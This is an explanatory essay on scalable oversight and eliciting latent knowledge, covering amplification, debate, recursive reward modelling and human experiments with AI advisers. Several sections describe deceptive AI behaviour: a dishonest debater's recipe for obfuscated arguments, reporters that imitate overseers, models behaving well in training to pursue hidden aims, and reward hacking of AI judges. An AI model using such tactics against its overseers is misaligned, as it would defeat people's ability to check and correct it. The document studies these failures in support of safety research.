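Dominance is a requirement on the overseer's beliefs, so an overseer can meet it without understanding how the computation works. For example, nobody could have guessed the coefficients of a linear regression fitted to a million house sales, but someone with the same data and the fitted line probably knows everything about houses that the regression has captured. The overseer can use the line because its predictions have been good. The overseer needs to understand more when a model's success depends on facts that never appear in predictions anyone can check, such as the presence of the photograph in front of the vault's camera.

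Even so, ascription universality requires a great deal, because *X* can be any quantity that the language can express, including ones that matter to nobody. Christiano and colleagues require less in the ARC report. In what they call *narrow* elicitation, they restrict the reporter to questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was going on. The reporter doesn't have to teach anyone a new concept, but important events can occur that people have no way of asking about.

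Their example of the replaced chair shows that a plain question can have a plain answer even if the AI pictures the world very differently. Suppose the AI describes everything in terms of constantly changing physical fields, and somebody asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If nothing has happened to the chair, the AI should say yes, although its own picture contains no object that stays the same. Now suppose somebody swapped the chair for an identical one. It would be clearly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because it has been there all along, even if the swap relied on principles that no human understands. People could argue about whether a chair replaced one tiny piece at a time was still "the same chair", but the same answer would be wrong there too, because what matters is whether the ordinary explanation of what people see is true.

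In the miasma example, people mistakenly believe that flu is caused by bad air, which they call miasma, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern of illness that people describe with that word. If a poisoner instead obtained the guest list and attacked all ten, the AI should say that there was no miasma. It doesn't have to explain germs in either case. Christiano and colleagues add that the idea of miasma is too vague for such a case ever to count against a proposal.

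"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to use powerful AI safely. It argues that people mainly need to know whether they are alive, healthy and free to go on learning, and that they can leave harder questions to their wiser future selves. If it is unclear whether somebody counts as alive, something has already gone wrong.

Subtle manipulation is the main exception. Suppose a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. No plain question about the viewer's health or safety would reveal a problem. Christiano and colleagues would instead ask the AI about many equally attractive futures in which the viewer saw other advertisements. If almost none of them led to paperclips, the actual outcome would be suspect. This requires the AI to reason about events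 that never happened, which they say may be an open problem of its own.

Restricting the reporter to narrow questions greatly reduces what people have to learn from it. In the transistor attack, they need the answer "the diamond is gone" and none of the physics. In the equation, *X* now covers only quantities that people understand. This makes an honest reporter's task easier, but it helps less with training one, because Φ can still contain anything about the predictor's beliefs. To check an answer, an overseer has to know every fact that bears on it, including the physics.

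### When understanding some cases is enough

Perhaps people could label only the cases they understand, if those labels determined the correct labels for the rest. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) worked out when this is possible for a related problem, inferring what people value from their feedback on an AI's behaviour. They propose modelling what the evaluator *believed* the AI had done, and treating the feedback as a judgement of that believed behaviour.

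One of their examples involves a person who overlooks a vulnerability in some code. To see how the inference works, suppose that people value working code at *w* points and subtract *u* points for a vulnerability. An evaluator gives three working programs these ratings:

| Program | What the evaluator believes | Rating | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vulnerability | No vulnerability | 10 | *w* |
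| Vulnerability in plain sight | Vulnerability | 4 | *w* − *u* |
| Hidden vulnerability | No vulnerability | 10 | *w* − *u* |

With a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, the first two ratings give *w* = 10 and *u* = 6, so the third program is worth only 4, even though the ratings taken at face value make it as good as the first. Understanding two of the programs was enough to value all three. Without the second program, *u* could have been any number, and nobody could have determined the third program's value. Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined in such cases the *ambiguity*.

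The general condition for the ambiguity to disappear is easy to put in simplified notation. Let *v* be a possible set of human values, *F*(*v*) the feedback that a person with those values would give, given their beliefs, and *G*(*v*) the actual worth of every behaviour according to those values. Feedback is enough if, for any two possible sets of values *v* and *v′*,

*F*(*v*) = *F*(*v′*) implies *G*(*v*) = *G*(*v′*).

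The evaluator can be wrong in many cases, as long as the feedback reflects, somewhere, everything that affects how good any behaviour is.

Developers will rarely know exactly what an evaluator believed, so Lang and Forré relax that requirement. A second model of the evaluator *covers* the true one if, for every set of values the true model allows, the second model has a setting that yields both the same feedback and the same actual worth. If the covering model also leaves no ambiguity, every setting that fits the feedback gives the right worth, because one of those settings matches the truth. A covering model can therefore include many features that the evaluator never thinks about. Lang and Forré suggest building such models with *foundation models*, large AI models trained on broad data.

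The result helps with only half of the vault problem. The developers could correct the third program's rating because they knew about its hidden vulnerability, but nobody knows the hidden fact in the vault. If an honest reporter supplied such facts, people would need to judge only enough understandable cases to reveal what they care about. But training that reporter also requires cases that distinguish an honest reporter from other reporters. The 1,000 labelled episodes don't do this, because direct translation did no better on them than an imitator that would miss the later attack.

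## How AI assistants could help people do science

People can label more episodes correctly only if they learn more, and a predictor may learn much faster than they do. The ARC report proposes using AI assistants to speed up human learning. Christiano and colleagues use *doing science* to mean all the normal ways in which people change their understanding of the world. These include an individual reading a book, taking a class or thinking through an argument, as well as humanity making observations, proposing hypotheses and running experiments.

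Assistants that mislead people would be worse than no assistants. The main proposals for avoiding this all involve training assistants only on tasks that people can repeatedly break into smaller tasks until a person can judge each piece directly.

Suppose the vault's log shows several short voltage dips inside the camera just before a thief arrives, but the clip shows the diamond in its place. An engineer wants to know whether the dips mean somebody corrupted the camera's memory. She can read a graph, a line in a datasheet or the result of one test, but she can't analyze the whole circuit.

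### Amplification

In amplification, the engineer asks each of several copies of the same AI model one smaller question, then combines the answers into a verdict. She asks how low the voltage falls, whether a dip that deep can change what the memory holds, whether the altered memory would still produce a believable picture, and whether something harmless, such as a door motor starting up, could cause the same dips.

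Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method. The model learns to predict the answer that the person and the copies reach together. At first its answers are useless, so the person answers a few easy questions alone and the model learns to reproduce those answers. The person can then use the model's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer in turn. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how they split questions and combine answers.

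If each question splits into five and this happens six times, the verdict depends on 15,625 small questions, although the engineer has read only five answers. She can rely on those answers to the extent that the same process worked one level down. The finished model has learned to give the final answer directly, perhaps by a different route, so it doesn't have to go through all these questions.

The process never checks the verdict against the world. How the person combines the smaller answers entirely determines what counts as a good answer, so the model will also learn any mistake the person makes regularly. The method assumes that a person working with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone, though even a team that is only 10 percent better gives the model something to learn from.

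Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, the model had to predict where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items. A question about 20 shuffles can be split into two questions, where the first ten take the item and where ten more take it from there. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a short program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real questions, such as the one about the camera.

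### Debate

In amplification, the copy that answers a small question has no stake in the main question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the helpers opposing goals. Two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judges which one gave the most useful true information. Each system's reward is its chance of winning, so the debate is zero-sum.

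One debater, Alice, says the voltage dips corrupted the camera. Bob says a door motor caused the dips and that they did no harm. Alice points out that the voltage fell below the minimum the memory chip needs. Bob replies that it recovered too quickly to matter. Alice presents a bench test in which equally short dips changed the chip's contents, and Bob has no answer. The engineer has to judge only the bench test, because Bob would have attacked a different step if he had thought he had a better chance there.

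A full justification of Alice's answer would cover every possible objection and every reply to it. The debate follows only one line of objections and replies, but it is informative because the opponent is free to choose that line. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, but can watch two professionals play out the game from there and count the score at the end.

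The method depends on its being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues show how powerful debate could be if this holds and both sides play perfectly. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be 1 if the judge accepts Alice's answer to question *q* after she says *x* and Bob replies *y*. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

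Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a judge who can make only quick checks can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The camera question shows how so few checks can be enough. Suppose a deterministic simulation of the camera's circuit takes a million steps. Alice states what the memory holds at the end and what it held halfway through. If her final state is wrong, one of the halves contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then states what the memory held at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the engineer can check.

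Irving and colleagues also ran a small test in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal.

### Recursive reward modelling

A third proposal uses helpers to judge finished work. In reward modelling, an AI agent learns to earn high scores from a *reward model*. Like the vault's second model, the reward model predicts a person's ratings. The person must be able to tell good work from bad. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggests *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained on easier tasks could help the person rate agents on harder ones.

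The engineer might begin with an agent that summarises test records, since she can check a summary herself. With the help of its summaries, she trains a second agent to find mistakes in bench tests. This agent then helps her train a third, which investigates the voltage dips and writes a full report on whether the camera was sound. She can judge the report without repeating the investigation, by deciding whether it stands up to the second agent's criticisms.

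Leike and colleagues assume that judging a result is usually easier than producing it, as reviewing a research paper is easier than writing one. They note that this fails for yes-or-no questions, because judging a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question, so they propose requiring an explanation too. Whether the dips corrupted the camera is a yes-or-no question, which is why the third agent has to write a report.

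The person also has to think of everything that matters. If no helper checks whether a door motor could cause the same dips, the third agent can ignore that possibility without losing reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list what to check and another look for omissions. They leave open whether errors build up along the chain. A misleading summary could hide a flaw in a bench test, and the engineer would then reward a report that relied on that test.

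### Labels from an assisted operator

Suppose the engineer learns by one of these methods that dips in a certain rhythm corrupt the camera's memory, while those from a door motor don't. With the assistants' help, she can now operate the vault to create training cases for the reporter. In one episode, she produces the harmful dips while an accomplice removes the diamond, and she labels the episode "gone" although the clip shows a diamond. In another, she runs the motor, leaves the diamond alone and labels the episode "safe". As with the transistor attack, a reporter that relies on the original human model gets the first episode wrong.

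Christiano and colleagues suggest that people who understand different things could each label the cases they understand, so not everybody would have to learn everything. They also expect the assistants to teach people while the predictor is still training. If all went well, this might even produce an AI that people could trust to run the vault in the operator's place.

All of this depends on the ARC report's assumption that the assistants really do science and describe their results as honestly as they can, given their abilities, time and resources. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that anybody knows how to train such assistants, and they say there may be no safe way to do it. They assume it because Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and had come to think that the most severe difficulties would remain even if both worked.

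Assuming that the assistants are honest doesn't by itself solve the original problem, because an assistant can be completely honest about the experiments it has run and the arguments it has checked without knowing what the predictor has inferred about a particular video clip. The assumption also makes sense in a game between a builder and a breaker, since an objection is stronger if it holds even when the assistants are honest. But anyone using the method needs the assumption to be true, since an operator misled by the assistants would label some examples wrongly, and training would then penalize the honest reporter for disagreeing with those labels.

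### Flaws that neither debater can find

The best-developed reason to doubt the assumption comes from debates between people. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates about physics questions with counterintuitive answers. Many of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made vague claims and later chose whichever meaning suited them. In response, the researchers planned to save a copy of the debater at the moment of each claim, so that the opponent could question a version that didn't know how the debate had continued.

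They found no rule to stop *obfuscated arguments*, their term for long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate. A dishonest debater can often build one. Suppose the camera was corrupted and Bob wants to deny it. He divides the log into 10,000 short intervals and claims that no harmful dip occurred in any of them. Alice has seen many such logs and can tell from the overall pattern that something is wrong, but she can't say where. If only one interval contains a harmful dip, an engineer who checks 100 at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it.

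If the camera was sound, an honest debater might give exactly the same argument, and every interval would pass. The two cases would look much the same to the engineer. In each, every step she checked would be correct, and the opponent would insist that the long argument contained a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from mathematics. RSA-2048 is a huge number that cryptographers made by multiplying two primes. A standard test shows it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can pick some number *X* and assert that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably identify the false one would also be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, since the judge could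 learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They could not find such a difference between honest and dishonest arguments in the physics debates.

They describe a general recipe for a debater who has to defend an answer that may be false:

1. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Make sure that the claim would really support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
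3. Argue that the claim is true and implies the answer.
4. Defend the new claim in the same way.

After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated many false assumptions from which almost anything follows.

Honest debaters, too, need long arguments that a single error would destroy, so a judge can't simply distrust all such arguments. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, and one was already about 30 steps long with less than half of it worked out. An expert often knows an answer through concepts that took years of experience to form. To convince someone who lacks those concepts, the expert has to spell everything out, and may then be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in the resulting argument.

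The PSPACE result doesn't help here because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. The argument must therefore be fairly short, or so robust that it fails only if many steps are wrong. They expect the same limit to apply to amplification. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that debate can still be useful, even though some questions stay undecided, if judges give probabilities and admit when a debate has taught them little.

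### Paying for uncertainty

Different rules could spare the honest debater from having to find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the two sides different jobs. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks it into smaller claims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely the claims are to be true.

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer to the question is "yes".
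2. Alice lists a few smaller claims that would settle the question. Bob gives a probability to every combination of them being true or false.
3. Bob's new figures imply a probability for the original question. Alice earns money if she correctly said whether his earlier estimate was too high or too low.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with it. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new figures.

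Let *p* be Bob's earlier estimate and *p′* the one that his new figures imply. Alice's answer *s* is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" or 0 for "about right". On average, she earns *s*(*p′* − *p*) times a factor that grows every round, and Bob loses the same amount. For example, if Bob first gave a probability of 0.2 that the camera was corrupted, Alice said "too low", and his new figures imply 0.7, she earns 0.5 times the factor on average.

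Now suppose Alice is the dishonest one. She says the camera is sound and supports this with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, though neither of them knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each claim is 90 percent likely to be true even though the conclusion is certainly false. Alice can gain only by pointing to a claim where Bob is badly wrong. She will probably pick a true one, where he is off by just 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01.

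Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for a debate of *d* rounds. If Alice can answer all the smaller claims correctly and her argument is *stable* to degree ρ, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. And for every Alice there is a Bob, needing not much more computation than she does, who holds her average earnings to at most

Pr(Alice is right)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. An Alice who is right about only 60 percent of questions therefore earns clearly less than one who is always right. The guarantee concerns averages, so she may still get away with a lie about a particular clip.

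The proof that a good Bob exists builds him step by step from the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him another way. The bound on his size also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round. With ten claims it includes a factor of 2^30, about a billion, so Alice has to keep her lists short.

Stability measures how much errors in an argument's smaller claims can affect its conclusion. An argument is stable to degree ρ if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller claim has probability at most ε of being wrong. Suppose the case for corruption is that most of 90 bench tests show it, and 60 do. Fifteen of those 60 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 60/15, or 4. If the conclusion needed all 60 results to be correct, one error would be enough to change it, and ρ would be 60. The original 2025 proof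 had a mistake in its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version lists them as coauthors.

Alice needs a stable argument to win with a true answer, but Bob can defeat a false answer even when the argument for it is unstable. The protocol is therefore safe when arguments are unstable, but it rejects honest ones along with dishonest ones, which leaves open Barnes and Christiano's problem of telling the two apart. How much this limits the protocol depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect them to in fields that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. For mathematical proofs, where every step has to hold, they suggest checking by computer instead.

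*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states which of her smaller claims are true. Bob then calculates whether her argument is too fragile, and if it is, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the claims at random, with probabilities set by the same calculation, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice's main answer is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving to another false claim, so a debate of *d* rounds catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. With three rounds of 90 claims each and a ρ of 4, this is at least a 1 in 64 chance. About 300 such debates would catch a lie with 99 percent probability, while checking everything would take 729,000 judgements.

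This guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can need substantially fewer human judgements on such problems if it can use people only by asking them questions. Checking fragile arguments therefore takes many human judgements under any protocol of this kind. A protocol that needed substantially fewer would have to rely on some knowledge of how people judge.

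Practical work is at an earlier stage. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports progress in preventing models from earning reward by exploiting weaknesses in an AI judge. It leaves for future work "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic check and where help with supervision would be most useful. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should make learning central to the subject. This fits the difficulty with the estimator, who is of little use unless training can find him.

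### Can the helpers keep up?

Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, raised a different worry in a discussion with Christiano in December 2022. Suppose an AI makes plans, and people can use AI supervisors to judge plans that reach a day ahead. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous. The supervisors have never dealt with such plans, so they approve it.

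Christiano asked what would let the planner, but not the supervisor, make this leap. In the version they discussed, both are parts of one model and learn from the same data. Training rewards the planner for plans that people approve of with the supervisor's help, and the supervisor for answers that hold up when people question it further. Alfour suggested that the planner might search the internet for new techniques and try ten until one worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the results too, and could give the planner a low reward for trying anything that looked risky.

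This is a good answer to the claim that supervisors *must* fall behind, but it doesn't show that they will keep up, because two parts of a model can share information without both using it. Christiano described his own work as being about such cases, where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers. He expected training to produce a supervisor that reports the planner's beliefs unless another scored better. But in the thousand episodes at the vault, a reporter that imitated well-informed people scored as well as the direct translator.

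Alfour also doubted that supervising one model would be enough. A model that takes notes and uses tools becomes part of a larger system, and more and more of the important reasoning may happen without supervision. Christiano agreed that even a pencil and paper can let a system think in ways that the model alone cannot. But he thought that if the planner builds or joins a larger system, people and their supervisors can judge that decision like any other, including its effect on safety. He asked where exactly this would fail. Alfour answered that the planner might become dangerous before it became good at keeping such systems safe, and that he didn't know how to arrange its training to prevent this.

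Christiano named two main ways AI-assisted supervision could fail. First, people's evaluations might not be good enough, which is the problem the assistants are supposed to solve. Second, the model might behave well in training only because doing so served some aim of its own, then pursue that aim once its situation changed. Better evaluations during training may not reveal such a model, since it would be giving the answers a well-informed judge wants to hear.

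## What people have learned with and from AI systems in experiments

Help from AI assistants has to improve the operator's verdict on the current case and leave the operator with an understanding that carries over to the next one. Researchers have tested for both effects in people, mostly in separate experiments.

How far the results apply to the vault depends on why the AI knew more than the people did. In some experiments, it had read a text that the researchers hid from the judges. In others, the researchers hid nothing, and the AI was more knowledgeable or skilled. Only the second kind resembles the vault, whose owners have the same footage as the predictor but can't work out as much from it.

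### Judging debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and divided them among five conditions. The questions concerned ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. In the main debate condition, each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in three turns of at most 100 words. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

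Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Judges in another condition questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for one statement and was right half the time. Researchers call this *consultancy* and often compare debate with it. Accuracy with consultancy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

Debate's advantage is smaller than it appears from the first pair of figures. The judges who read debates started below 50 percent, so they had more room to improve, and they finished only about nine points ahead of the judges with one adviser. They were still wrong more than four times in ten. Training a reporter on labels of that quality would be dangerous in the vault, because the reporter can learn any mistakes that follow a pattern.

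Combining judges improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debates to 65.3 percent after them. Letting judges discuss a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy. Answers in which judges had at least 85 out of 100 confidence were right 75 percent of the time, but only 27.6 percent of answers met that threshold. This gives some support to the ARC report's suggestion of penalising a reporter only when a labeller is confident, although a quarter of these confident answers were wrong.

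The debaters had no text that the judges lacked, so their advantage was in ability. That advantage was modest, since anyone could have looked up the disputed facts. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies facts a judge doesn't know, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. They also acknowledge that the questions needed no long chains of reasoning and that no outside experts checked the statements.

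AI judges weaker than the debaters gained less from reading the debates than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Three small open models also got worse, one by about 25 points. These results are a reason for caution about any scheme that saves people's time by letting AI systems judge in their place.

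Earlier successes with debate depended on hidden information. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found something similar in 2024 with language models as debaters, and their human judges benefited substantially. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates in 2022 had failed to help people with hard reading questions. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave AI judges no consistent advantage when no text was hidden from them. A hidden text makes the judge's task easier because an honest debater can quote the passage that settles the question. The predictor's conclusion about the diamond may not rest on anything that can be quoted so easily.

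Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, combined the two kinds of gap. Their 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of the mainstream scientific view, assessed claims about COVID-19. The AI advisers were copies of GPT-4o that also had reference sources to cite. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 sessions with a single adviser. Both formats helped the sceptical judges, and the difference between the formats could have been due to chance.

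The sessions with one adviser show how easily a fluent model can mislead people. In 140 of them, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge was still right at the end in only 49 percent of those sessions. This setup, called consultancy, is a harsh comparison because it assigns the adviser a false answer half the time. A model that gives its own best answer would usually mislead people less often.

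Debate doesn't fully protect judges from persuasive style either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people AI debates about detective stories. Tricks such as padding and jargon moved verdicts 8.6 points towards whichever side used them.

### When people would do better to defer

Real overseers will usually know which answer the AI prefers and that the AI is often right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people in this position. Its 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. They could question a GPT-3.5 model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Recchia and colleagues chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was correct on three of the four.

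Participants were right about 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75 percent by always accepting the model's direct answer. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on questions where the model's direct answer was wrong.

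In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 percent of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list, written by GPT-4, of points worth checking. Experts had confirmed that for each wrong answer, at least one point on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the error. The freelancers with the list scored 73 percent and those without it 74 percent. Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

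In the first wave of 67 people, the list even seemed to do harm, since those who had it scored 72 percent and the rest scored 74 percent. Recchia and colleagues then changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer, and the difference disappeared in the second wave. They hadn't planned to test the waves separately, so the harm may not be real. There is stronger evidence that the list didn't help. Even with weeks of work and access to the whole web, neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer.

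These results also cast doubt on an earlier success. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse if they continued the conversation past one turn. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

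*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases in which people were still more accurate than AI. An AI fact-checker and ordinary human raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and their answers were compared with labels from high-quality human raters. The fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, and a majority vote of the ordinary raters was right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right on only 60.5 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for the ordinary raters. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

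Jain and colleagues then gave nine groups of raters different kinds of AI help with the uncertain sentences, and gave a tenth group none. The groups averaged about 72 people. Individual raters without help were right 69.3 percent of the time. Those who saw the AI's search results and the passages it had picked as evidence were right 73.3 percent of the time, and no other kind of help made a clear difference. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. A one-turn debate, in which raters saw two opposing write-ups side by side, didn't help either. When raters saw the evidence and their answers were combined by majority vote, people and AI together were right 91.3 percent of the time.

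Once raters had practiced, the evidence no longer made them more accurate, and the version that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. By this later round, the unaided accuracy of raters from the same pool had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set. The experiment supports sending people the cases where an AI is unsure, provided that its confidence is reliable. But the raters were better than the AI on those cases, and the vault's owners need help with cases where they are worse than the AI.

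Similarly, CriticGPT, an AI critic that points out flaws in another model's work, outperformed individual people in 2024, but people working with it did no better than it did alone, according to Jain and colleagues.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A judge can give the right verdict after a debate without learning anything that helps with the next case. Carro and colleagues tested for this by asking some judges about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. These judges were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent before the debate, but the difference could be due to chance. In a chess study, researchers went further and tried to teach people ideas that seemed to exist only in a machine.

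AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far stronger than any person. It has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure that explores how the game might continue. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that top players could learn. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed on to someone who can then use it to solve a problem.

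They began with positions that were likely to involve advanced ideas, namely those where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones that it had considered. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activity in one layer of the network at step *t* of the preferred continuation, written as a long list of numbers, and *z*ₜ⁻ the activity at the same step of a worse one. A candidate concept is a list of numbers *v*, most of them zero, such that

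*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*.

The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. The condition therefore requires the concept to be at least as strong all along the preferred line as along the worse one. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The method assumes that the network represents a concept as a single direction in its activity, so it would miss any concept represented in a more complicated way.

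Schut and colleagues had checked the method on familiar concepts, for which people had already labelled examples. The lists it found usually applied to new examples. Strengthening a concept in the network's activity also made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses the concept.

Many of the new candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

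- *Teachability.* They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, comparing it with a student that had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
- *Novelty.* They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the patterns of activity in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates.

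Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. The novelty filter is indirect, because it measures how well human games, as AlphaZero represents them, express a concept. Strong players may understand an idea that rarely appears in their games.

The grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept at each of three stages. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and some of its calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues reported the scores without naming the players.

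| Grandmaster | Puzzles at each stage | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The natural move was to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance left a weakness near Black's king. In one continuation, the weakness was serious enough that White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The grandmaster who tried this puzzle had chosen the natural move, but understood the reason for the detour after seeing AlphaZero's calculations. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and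 two of four new ones after it.

The experiment failed to teach another concept, which involved valuing space and active pieces above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-stage puzzle but rejected its move in a similar puzzle at the end. Schut and colleagues suggest that people may need more examples to learn such ideas. They also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, so the scores may understate what the players had learned.

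All four players improved, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. There was no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, or who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. The final puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves without learning any particular concept. The second explanation is plausible because the artificial students trained on a concept's positions also improved on unrelated positions, though by less. Schut and colleagues could separate learning the concept from this general improvement for the artificial students, because they had trained others on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

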